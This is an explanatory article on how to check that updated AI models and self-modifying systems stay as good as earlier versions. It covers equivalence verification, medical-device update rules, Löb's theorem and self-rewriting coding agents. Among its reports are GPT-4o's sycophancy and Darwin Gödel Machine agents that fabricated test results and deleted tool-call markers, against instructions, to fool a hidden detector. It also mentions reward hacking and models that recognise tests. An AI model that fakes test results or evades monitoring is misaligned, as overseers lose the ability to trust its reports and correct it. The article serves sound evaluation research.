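A trained model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining can change all the weights at once, so an engineer can't predict from those changes which answers will differ. The owner usually wants a better model, which means some answers should change, so equivalence is the wrong standard for the model as a whole. The owner has to decide which behaviour must stay the same and how much worse the new version may be.

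### Equivalence of neural networks

Some updates, such as pruning a network by removing weights so that it runs faster, are supposed to change its behavior very little. For such cases, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses two definitions of equivalence over a chosen region of inputs. ε-equivalence means that the two networks' outputs for the same input always differ by less than a tolerance ε. Top-1 equivalence means that both networks always give the highest score to the same answer.

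Keeping a model's outputs within a set tolerance doesn't guarantee that its top answer stays the same, or vice versa. Suppose an image classifier scores a picture 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", and its pruned version scores it 0.49 and 0.51. The scores are within a tolerance of 0.05, but the top answer has changed. If the scores had gone from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40, the top answer would be the same, but the difference would exceed the tolerance.

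An obvious way to prove ε-equivalence is to calculate the range of possible outputs for each network and compare the ranges. This gives very loose results because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, also tracks the difference between the networks from layer to layer. Let x be the values that enter a layer in the old network and y those in the new one. The layer multiplies them by its weights, W₁ or W₂, and adds constants, b₁ or b₂. The difference between the results is

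(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the effect of changes in this layer. Each result then passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. This can shrink a difference but cannot enlarge it.

Here is a small network from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026), next to a version with one changed weight. The inputs p and q range from 0 to 1.

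```
old:  a = ReLU(p + q)        new:  a = ReLU(1.1p + q)
      b = ReLU(p - q)              b = ReLU(p - q)
      output = a + b               output = a + b
```

In the old network, a is at most 2 and b at most 1, so the output lies between 0 and 3. The same reasoning gives a range of 0 to 3.1 for the new network. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 3.1. Tracking the difference between the two networks shows that a changes by 0.1p and b doesn't change, so the outputs never differ by more than 0.1.

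VeryDiff stores such differences as linear formulas like 0.1p. If a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, no linear formula describes its output exactly, so the tool adds a term for the possible error. These errors build up over many layers. When the final bound is too loose, the tool can split the input region into smaller pieces and analyze each one.

For ε-equivalence, VeryDiff was typically more than ten times as fast as competing tools in eight of nine comparisons. Tracking the difference between the two models did not help with top-1 equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues argue that this limit applies to any method that tracks differences. A large region of inputs usually includes some for which two answers have almost the same score, and even a tiny difference between the models can then change which answer comes first. They therefore propose a third standard, which requires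 the same answer only where the classification is confident.

Both ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence are coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The networks that tools can check are still small, whereas large language models have billions of weights. TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues built on VeryDiff's propagation method, handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer, or six layers of 50. It compares one network's answers to two similar inputs instead of comparing two networks, and the previous best tool for that task handled 15 ReLUs. Because worst-case bounds grow in compressed networks, *SimCert* (2026) offers probabilistic certificates instead.

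### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

Companies that update large language models rely on tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

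OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes. During training, the model writes responses, a mix of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

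Before release, OpenAI's update generally did well in automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

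The A/B test measured whether users liked the responses, and people often like agreement, so a larger test would probably just have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy more directly by sending both versions the same messages, such as descriptions of reckless plans, and counting how often each version endorsed the plans. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the testers would not have needed a new standard.

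OpenAI has since decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the ratings look good.

### Three faults that left Claude's weights unchanged

A model's responses can also get worse without retraining if there is a fault in the software that runs the model and chooses each word from its output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025.

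The first problem began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones, so some users repeatedly got bad results while others noticed nothing.

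The second fault was a wrong setting on some servers, starting on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the response. A few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault appeared when Anthropic tried to repair an older one. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks at random from the most likely ones. Some of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and some used 32-bit. Near 0.4, the 16-bit format has steps of about 0.002, so it stores 0.400 and 0.401 as the same number, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped altogether. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024.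 In late August 2025, it fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a compiler bug. That bug sometimes caused a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens to give completely wrong results. The errors could depend on unrelated operations or on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a staged release. It says these checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The results also varied too much by chance. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers and are all answered wrongly, the score falls to about 79.4%, but chance alone typically moves such a score by 1.3 points. For the drop to be three times the typical random variation between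 two runs, each run would need about 70,000 questions.

Users' complaints were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms and affected different services. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on the live service, and developed tests that better distinguished a working implementation from a broken one. It also switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens, which made the service slightly less efficient.

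When the weights stay the same, equivalence is again a reasonable standard. An engineer can give two implementations the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token, which is much more sensitive than comparing benchmark scores. The comparison needs a tolerance because correct implementations can round numbers differently. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) notes that these differences make testing unreliable. It describes a way to prove, by applying rules that turn one calculation into another, that implementations in different programming frameworks match. This method avoids the size limit on tools like VeryDiff because it compares the structure of the calculations and doesn't have to bound the effect of changed weights, but it can't establish anything about a retrained model.

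### A regression in newer Claude models

A new model can be better overall and still be worse for one group of customers. In July 2026, Ronacher reported a fault that affected Pi, a program that lets a model edit files. To make an edit, the model sends Pi a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new one. Unlike older Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that Pi had not defined, such as `requireUnique`. The replacement texts were correct in every faulty request that Ronacher inspected, but Pi rejected the requests because of the extra fields and asked the model to try again.

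Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models with its own coding tool, Claude Code, or something similar. Claude Code ignores unknown fields and repairs many other small errors. In training, a model could therefore send a slightly wrong request and still complete the task and earn a reward. This is a hypothesis, because Anthropic doesn't publish the details of its training.

The fault appeared only in some long sessions in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem, never when Ronacher gave it a single new request to edit a file. When he continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 got about 20% of its requests wrong. A test suite of short requests would have missed this. A model that can recognise a test may also act differently in it. The UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) replayed a test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project, and found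 that newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested.

The problem disappeared when Ronacher turned on strict tool use, which stops the model from generating any token that would break the required format. This restriction works for any version of the model, so the customer doesn't have to check the format again after each update. It can't ensure that the text inside the fields is correct.

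### Approving future updates in advance

The rules on what an update may change are more formal for medical software. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its model every few months could need a new application each time. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then install any update that follows the plan without a new application.

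FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the FDA's 2025 version keeps:

- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on new scans or accepting images from another make of scanner
- a protocol for making, testing and installing each change, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the maker will reduce the risks

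The tests have to cover any performance that the update might affect, even if the update isn't meant to change it. They must use data that was not used in training. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If an update fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and not install the update. Updates also have to keep the device within its approved purpose, so a program approved to find strokes could not be updated under its plan to find tumours.

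Under the plan, the FDA approves a procedure, so the plan's value depends on the pass marks and the test data. The maker runs the tests, although the FDA can take legal action if the maker departs from the plan.

Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the first maker has updated the existing device under its plan, the law requires another company to compare its new device with the version that the FDA approved before those updates.

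### Bio-creep

If each update to a model is allowed to perform slightly worse than the version before it, the small losses can add up to a large one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. A new drug may be approved if it is not much worse than the current one, and then become the standard for the next drug.

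One of their examples is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. In the maker's trial, its sensitivity, the share of blockages it found, was 87%. If the rule allows each update to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, sensitivity could fall to 67% after 20 approved updates. The same thing happens with ε-equivalence, since 20 updates, each within a tolerance of ε, can add up to a difference of almost 20ε.

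The loss can be harder to notice when there are two measures. Feng and colleagues simulated a rule that accepts an update if sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the model correctly clears) each fall by no more than five points and at least one improves. Each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update looks like a reasonable trade, but any two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points.

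In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the sensitivity at the end of each simulation, averaged over 50 runs.

| What each new version must match, within the margin | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the first version stays in use | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
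| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, the model lost about seven points over about ten approvals when each new version was compared only with the last one. Comparing only with the first version prevented most of that loss, but in the second simulation it let the model lose much of what it had gained, because an improved model can get a lot worse before it falls below the original. To prevent both kinds of loss, Feng and colleagues compare each new version with every version approved so far, using data collected after the developer proposed the new version. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals over a series of updates.

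Feng and colleagues' rule is stricter than the two comparisons that the FDA recommends. Suppose a program improves from 87% to 92% over several updates, and the plan allows a one-point loss against both the original and the last version. Later updates could lower it one point at a time to 86%. Under Feng and colleagues' rule, updates would still be compared with the version that reached 92%, so nothing below 91% would pass. The FDA's two comparisons are a minimum, and a maker could add a comparison with the best earlier version to its plan.

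The stricter rule also delays good updates, because it requires more evidence. In a simulation where each proposal was four points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under one form of the rule and 77.1% when proposals were compared only with the last version.

The bigger limitation is that the guarantee assumes patients and scans stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also points out this weakness. If a hospital buys new scanners, a version that was better last year may be worse now, and the old test results no longer show which version to use. When Feng and colleagues simulated models whose ranking kept changing, their rule gave an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

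OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and the company says that over the same period far more people started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If sycophancy increased slightly with each update, every version could pass a comparison with the one before it. Comparing with an older version would reveal the increase, but only if the test included the kinds of conversation that people had since begun to have. For medical software, Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

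## A proof checker that replaces itself, and the limit set by Löb's theorem

Tests can only show that an updated model is probably no worse than the old one. The owner of a theorem prover can get a stronger guarantee by stating exactly what the new version must preserve and proving that it does. Milawa, which Jared Davis built for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, is a theorem prover that can replace its own core. It installs each new version only after a proof, and compares every version with the first.

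*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a prover that starts with a simple checker and works up to a powerful one. Provers that are good at finding proofs are complicated, so they may contain bugs that let them accept a false statement. The developers of ACL2, the prover Milawa imitates, fixed about 40 reasoning errors between 1998 and 2009. A very simple checker is easier to trust, but its proofs must spell out every tiny step, which makes them enormous.

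### The first checker and the claim about its replacement

The first checker, Level 1, is about 800 lines of Lisp. It confirms that each step of a proof is an axiom, an earlier theorem or the result of applying one of a few basic rules. About 900 more lines keep track of definitions and theorems and carry out the user's commands. The checker and this additional code form Milawa's kernel.

One basic rule, "cut", goes from "A or B" and "not A or C" to "B or C". Another allows a proof to state "not A or A" for any formula A. No basic rule swaps the two sides of an "or", so a Level 1 proof has to do it like this:

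1. A or B (already proved)
2. not A or A
3. B or A (cut, from 1 and 2)

The Level 2 checker accepts the swap as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts. One of them, which regroups "(A or B) or C" as "A or (B or C)", saves seven steps each time.

To install a new checker, the user gives the command `switch`. The kernel carries it out only if the user has already proved a theorem called the fidelity claim:

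For every x and every formula φ, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then there is a proof of φ that Level 1 accepts.

For the swap, Davis wrote a function that takes any proof of "A or B" and adds the two missing steps. He then proved that the result always passes Level 1 and ends in "B or A". Once the kernel has checked this argument, nobody needs to run the function. Moore stresses in *Milawa* that the detailed proof "does not have to be generated", because Davis has proved that it exists.

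The fidelity claim is a form of refinement because the new checker may accept only what the old one allowed. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, point out that a checker that rejected every proof would be safe to install, though useless. Milawa's later checkers also accept the older kinds of proof step, so they can prove exactly the same formulas as Level 1, with shorter proofs.

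### Ten replacements

Milawa goes through ten replacements, ending with Level 11. A single Level 11 step can split a problem into cases, simplify each case with hundreds of earlier theorems and put the results together.

Davis used this finished prover to find the fidelity proofs, but he didn't rely on it to check them. He writes that using a prover to check itself would be like asking someone "Do you ever lie?" He had a program translate the proofs into more basic steps, so that Level 1 checked the proof about Level 2, Level 2 checked the proof about Level 3, and so on. Level 1 couldn't check them all because some of the proofs would have been too large for his computers.

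The table shows how one theorem about the way Milawa evaluates expressions gets easier to prove at higher levels. Lisp stores a proof as nested pairs, so the number of pairs measures the proof's size.

| Checker | Kinds of step it adds | Size of the proof (millions of pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Basic rules | Ran out of memory | – |
| Level 2 | Rules for "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
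| Level 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 1.5 hours |
| Level 7 | Splitting into cases | 222 | 31 minutes |
| Level 9 | Simplifying with earlier theorems | 129 | 7 minutes |
| Level 11 | All of the prover's methods | 27 | 3 minutes |

Davis had worried about the move from Level 1 to Level 2 because its proof had to use only basic steps. The proof took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes, though most of the theorems were general groundwork. The complete set has 13,563 theorems and fills 8.4 gigabytes.

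A fault in a computer or a Lisp system could make an invalid proof pass, so Davis ran the proof check on 18 combinations of machine and Lisp system. Eleven finished, taking from 19 hours to 13 days. The others crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

### A proof about the whole system

After this, anyone who trusts the kernel and the Lisp system that runs it can also trust Level 11. Davis and Magnus Myreen then used a separate proof assistant, HOL4, to justify trusting both. They proved that Milawa's rules lead only to true formulas, that the kernel follows those rules even when it switches checkers, and that a new Lisp system called Jitawa runs the kernel correctly. The proof covers Jitawa's machine code, which is about 8,200 processor instructions.

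Their final theorem is that, for every possible input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas as theorems. A program that always stopped with an error would satisfy this too, so they also ran all ten replacements on Jitawa. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on a fast conventional Lisp system.

The work exposed two bugs in the kernel, which many careful people had already read. One was a harmless omission from a table. The other let the kernel accept definitions with badly formed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen saw no way to prove anything false with either. The trusted base still includes HOL4, the model of the processor, the operating system and a short C program that starts Jitawa. Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years.

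### The Gödel machine

Milawa's kernel checks that a replacement is safe, but Davis had to decide which replacements would be useful. He measured which kinds of step made proofs long and added shortcuts for them. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would also make that decision itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes it as an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code if it can prove that the change is beneficial.

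One part of the machine acts in the world and collects rewards, while another searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, its environment and its rewards. Let u be the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It installs a rewrite only after proving that

u(install this rewrite now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching).

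The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the current program might find later. A proof therefore shows that installing the rewrite now is better than waiting. Each rewrite is optimal in this sense if the axioms are true.

This theorem is much harder to prove than equivalence. Suppose the rewrite is a faster sorting function. To prove that it returns the same results as the old one, the machine needs only the code of the two functions. A proof that installing it is worthwhile must also account for how often the machine will sort, what reward the saved time will bring, how long the installation will take and what else the machine might have found in the meantime. The unchanged parts of the program matter too, unlike in most equivalence proofs, because the value of the saved time depends on how they use it.

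The axioms about the environment are an even bigger problem. Nobody can write down the true probabilities of everything that might happen to a machine in the real world. If the axioms are wrong, a valid proof can justify a harmful rewrite. Milawa's fidelity claim avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the world outside the program. Later systems named after the Gödel machine evaluate their changes with tests instead of proofs.

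A rewrite can also replace the part that searches for proofs. The machine then has to predict what the new searcher will approve, and it would help to show that anything the new searcher proves will be true. Löb's theorem rules out this argument if the new searcher uses the same axioms as the machine.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules, that is strong enough to express statements about its own proofs. Basic arithmetic is enough, because a proof can be coded as a number. Write □P for "T proves P". In 1955, Martin Löb proved the following:

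If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. Anyone who trusts T would accept it for every P, but by Löb's theorem, a consistent T can prove it only for statements that T already proves. For example, if T proved the formula where P is "0 = 1", T would also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: T can prove that L is equivalent to □L → P, or "if T proves L, then P". The proof also uses three facts about T: if T proves A, it can prove □A; it can prove □A → □□A; and from □(A → B) and □A it can derive □B. The proof assumes that T proves □P → P.

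1. If □L, then □(□L → P), because of what L means.
2. If □L, then also □□L. Together with step 1, this gives □P. So T proves □L → □P.
3. By the assumption, □P gives P. So T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L. It therefore also proves □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves P.

### An agent that wants to build its successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to an agent that builds other agents. Suppose the agent acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. Building a faster successor that follows the same rule is also an action, so the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

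The agent knows the successor's code, so for any action b it can prove

the successor does b → □(b is safe).

What it needs is

the successor does b → b is safe.

The missing step is □(b is safe) → b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that b is safe. The agent could check every action itself in advance, but a successor is supposed to handle situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent would then gain little from having one. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to agents that build similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

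Even if everything T proves is true, the agent can't establish this by reasoning in T. The obstacle therefore doesn't mean that T is wrong or that a successor using exactly the same theory is unsafe.

### How Milawa avoids the obstacle

Milawa's fidelity claim is that if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then Level 1 has a proof of φ. The claim doesn't take the further step from φ having a proof to φ being true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from proving it. The claim would hold even if Level 1 were unsound. If Level 1 could prove 0 = 1, a faithful replacement might prove it too.

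People supply the missing step from outside the system. Suppose Level 2 accepts a proof that Level 3 is faithful. Since Level 2 is faithful, a Level 1 proof of the same claim exists. Concluding that Level 3 is faithful still requires believing that what Level 1 proves is true. The `switch` command relies on that belief, which Milawa doesn't prove. Davis supports it with an ordinary mathematical argument that people can read and a checker simple enough for them to inspect.

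The later proof in HOL4 was also done outside Milawa. It needed a stronger logic than Milawa's, which HOL4 has, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency. John Harrison faced the same limit when he studied HOL Light, a prover whose logic is close to HOL4's. According to Davis and Myreen, he added an axiom to prove that HOL Light's ordinary logic is consistent. Separately, he used the ordinary logic to prove that a version with one axiom removed is consistent.

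This solution limits every later version of Milawa to the formulas that its first checker, Level 1, could prove with unlimited time and memory. Level 11 is far faster, but it has the same limit. For example, a user might want to add the axiom "Level 1 never proves 0 = 1". This is true if Level 1 is sound, and the people who trust Milawa already believe it. But Level 1 can't prove it, so a checker that accepted it would not be faithful and the kernel would not install it. The process also can't repair a mistake in the standard itself, and people had to fix the two bugs in the kernel.

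The same bargain is open to any program that only has to stay equivalent to a fixed reference version.

### Proposed ways round

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Adding to a theory T₀ the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true gives a theory T₁. Doing the same to T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉, which can trust one that uses T₉₈. But after 100 generations the agents are back to T₀ and can't approve another successor of this kind. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it, even though the system is supposed to improve.

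Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests having the agent prove that there will be safety proofs for its successor's actions, instead of proving that the actions will be safe. This is easy to prove if the successor acts only on such proofs, as the first formula in the previous example shows. Payor notes that the idea is not new. Like Milawa, the approach leaves the step from proof to truth to someone who trusts T from outside. In its simplest form, it also gets more complicated with each generation. The first agent in a chain of three can prove only that there will be a proof that there will be a safety proof, and by Löb's theorem T can't generally remove the extra layer.

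Another approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can build a successor if it expects the results to be at least as good as without one, and doesn't have to prove that every action will be safe. Armstrong didn't show that these agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall plan for all the observations it might make, instead of deciding afresh after each one.

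These results need strong assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* questions the one about how well the agent knows which option will turn out best. If this knowledge can be wrong by an amount ε, the guarantee weakens by the same amount, and the agent may still prefer to modify itself for an apparent gain of up to ε. The guarantee becomes exact only if the error shrinks to zero for all possible modifications together as the agent learns. The approach also shares a weakness with the Gödel machine, since an agent with bad probabilities can expect good results from a bad successor.

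Some researchers doubt that the obstacle matters much in practice. Engineers prove useful facts about real programs despite Rice's theorem, and a powerful system might never need to change its basic logic. Milawa supports this view, because a fixed standard was enough for ten replacements and a large gain in speed.

The usual reply is that a system might modify itself a vast number of times. If each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the system's goals, about 1,000 of them will do so. To keep the chance of any damage below 1%, the risk per change must be below about one in 100 billion. Showing this with tests would take about 300 billion independent trials without a failure, by the rule of three. This is a good argument for proofs but a weaker one for self-approval, because all the proofs could refer to the same fixed standard, as Milawa's do. The obstacle returns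 when the system has to change the standard and nobody outside it can judge the new one.

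## AI agents that rewrite their own code

The Gödel machine needs a proof that each rewrite is worthwhile, and nobody can supply one for a working AI agent. Even a sensible change, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, may improve results with one model and worsen them with another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proof with benchmark scores.

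### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The machine is a coding agent, made up of a language model and a Python program that gives the model its instructions and tools. Only the program changes. The first version had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few children.
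2. A model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the new version.
4. The new version attempts ten benchmark tasks in a sandbox. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and usually goes on to 50 more tasks.

The archive also keeps versions that score worse than their parents, because a later edit may build on them. The best version in the main run had two such ancestors.

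That run used SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful edits included a tool that replaces one passage instead of the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. The SWE-bench edits also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the run. With that model, the first version solved 19% of the tasks and the best version solved 59.5%.

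Luck alone would produce some apparent gain, because the best of many noisy scores usually overstates the true success rate. If all 80 new versions had a true success rate of 20%, the top scorer would still solve about a third of 60 tasks. But it would almost never solve half, and Zhang and colleagues retested the leading versions on 200 tasks. Most of the rise to 50% must therefore be real, though the noise makes it hard to tell whether any single edit helped.

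### Higher scores without the work

An agent can run tests to check its own changes while working on a task. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote a test command and its results as ordinary text without running anything. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the project, adds that this text became part of the agent's record of the session. The agent later relied on it and treated its changes as tested.

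The researchers then set the machine the goal of stopping these false reports. The agent's program already put special markers around the record of each real tool call. A hidden detector lowered the score if the markers appeared in the model's own text, since this meant the model was imitating a tool call. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 without evading the detector, and its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting text about tool calls that had never happened. Another version scored a perfect 2 after only two edits because it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and the detector could no longer identify imitated calls.

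The agent could not see the detector while it edited its own code. But the detector read logs that the agent's program produced, so the version under test controlled the logs used to judge it. A simple regression test that makes one real tool call and checks for its markers would have rejected the edit. The researchers found the edit because the archive records every change to the code. They had seen more cheating of this kind when the agent could see the detector.

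A more general defence is to score each version again on tasks the agent never sees. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this to thousands of runs by three leading models to find cases where the visible score rose but the real result did not improve.

### Successors in 2026

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent whose job is to improve other programs, such as code that trains machine-learning models. The agent sees one score while it works on a task, but a hidden score on other data decides whether the new version replaces the old one. Every version has the same budget, so none can win by using more resources.

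In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people at the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. Picking the best of so many private scores again favours versions that scored well by luck, but the final version also matched or beat the company's agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking (raising the measured score without achieving what the task was for) fell from 55% to 32%, although the acceptance rule did not directly reward this.

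Most systems base each edit on a single failed run. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, also let the agent compare its runs on several tasks, or its own run with another version's run on the same task. A fault that recurs across tasks is more likely to lie in the agent than in any one task. The researchers raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the program around the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 30.7% with an older model, so the difference is weak evidence of which method is better.

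The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the routine that proposes new features. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that routine editable, but in their main experiments they kept the tests and the rule for choosing which versions to modify next fixed. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that the test limits how much all such systems can improve, because it is their only definition of progress.

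### An error budget for repeated updates

An agent that tries hundreds of edits will eventually make a useless one that passes its test by luck. If 40 edits make no difference and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits this risk for the whole series of updates, however long.

The owner first chooses δ, the acceptable chance of ever installing an update that is no improvement. When the agent proposes a candidate, the owner freezes it, draws fresh test tasks at random and runs both versions on each task. A task counts as +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The owner installs the candidate only if the average is high enough to pass a statistical test. For attempt number k, that test may have at most this chance of passing a candidate that is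 no better than the current version:

αₖ = δ/(k(k+1)).

The proof that the total risk stays within δ is short. Let Bₖ be the event that candidate k is no improvement and the owner installs it anyway. Its probability is at most αₖ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(B₁ or B₂ or …) ≤ δ/(1×2) + δ/(2×3) + δ/(3×4) + …

Since 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), the right-hand side equals

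δ × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …] = δ,

because everything after the first 1 cancels.

The proof doesn't require the attempts to be independent. The agent can study earlier results before it proposes the next candidate, as long as the owner draws the test tasks after freezing that candidate. Rejected candidates also use up part of the budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

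If the measure never changes and every installed update is a real improvement, the score cannot drift downwards. The rule therefore prevents bio-creep on that measure with probability at least 1 − δ. It does not protect behaviour the measure leaves out.

### What the guarantee costs

A simple version of the test accepts a candidate if its average over n tasks exceeds √(2 ln(1/αₖ)/n). If the true gain is μ, the test has at least a 1 − β chance of accepting the candidate when

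n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

For a gain of one percentage point at the tenth attempt, with δ = 0.05 and a 90% chance of acceptance, the values are μ = 0.01, α₁₀ = 0.05/110 and β = 0.1. The two square roots are 2.774 and 1.517, and the square of their sum is 18.42. Multiplying by 20,000 gives about 368,000 comparisons.

| Attempt | Allowed chance of error | Comparisons for a 1-point gain | Comparisons for a 10-point gain |
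|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 236,000 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 368,000 | 3,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 503,000 | 5,000 |

The number of attempts matters much less than the size of the gain. Polyglot has 225 tasks, so 368,000 comparisons would require running both versions about 1,600 times on each one. Even then, the result would show only that the new version is better at those 225 tasks.

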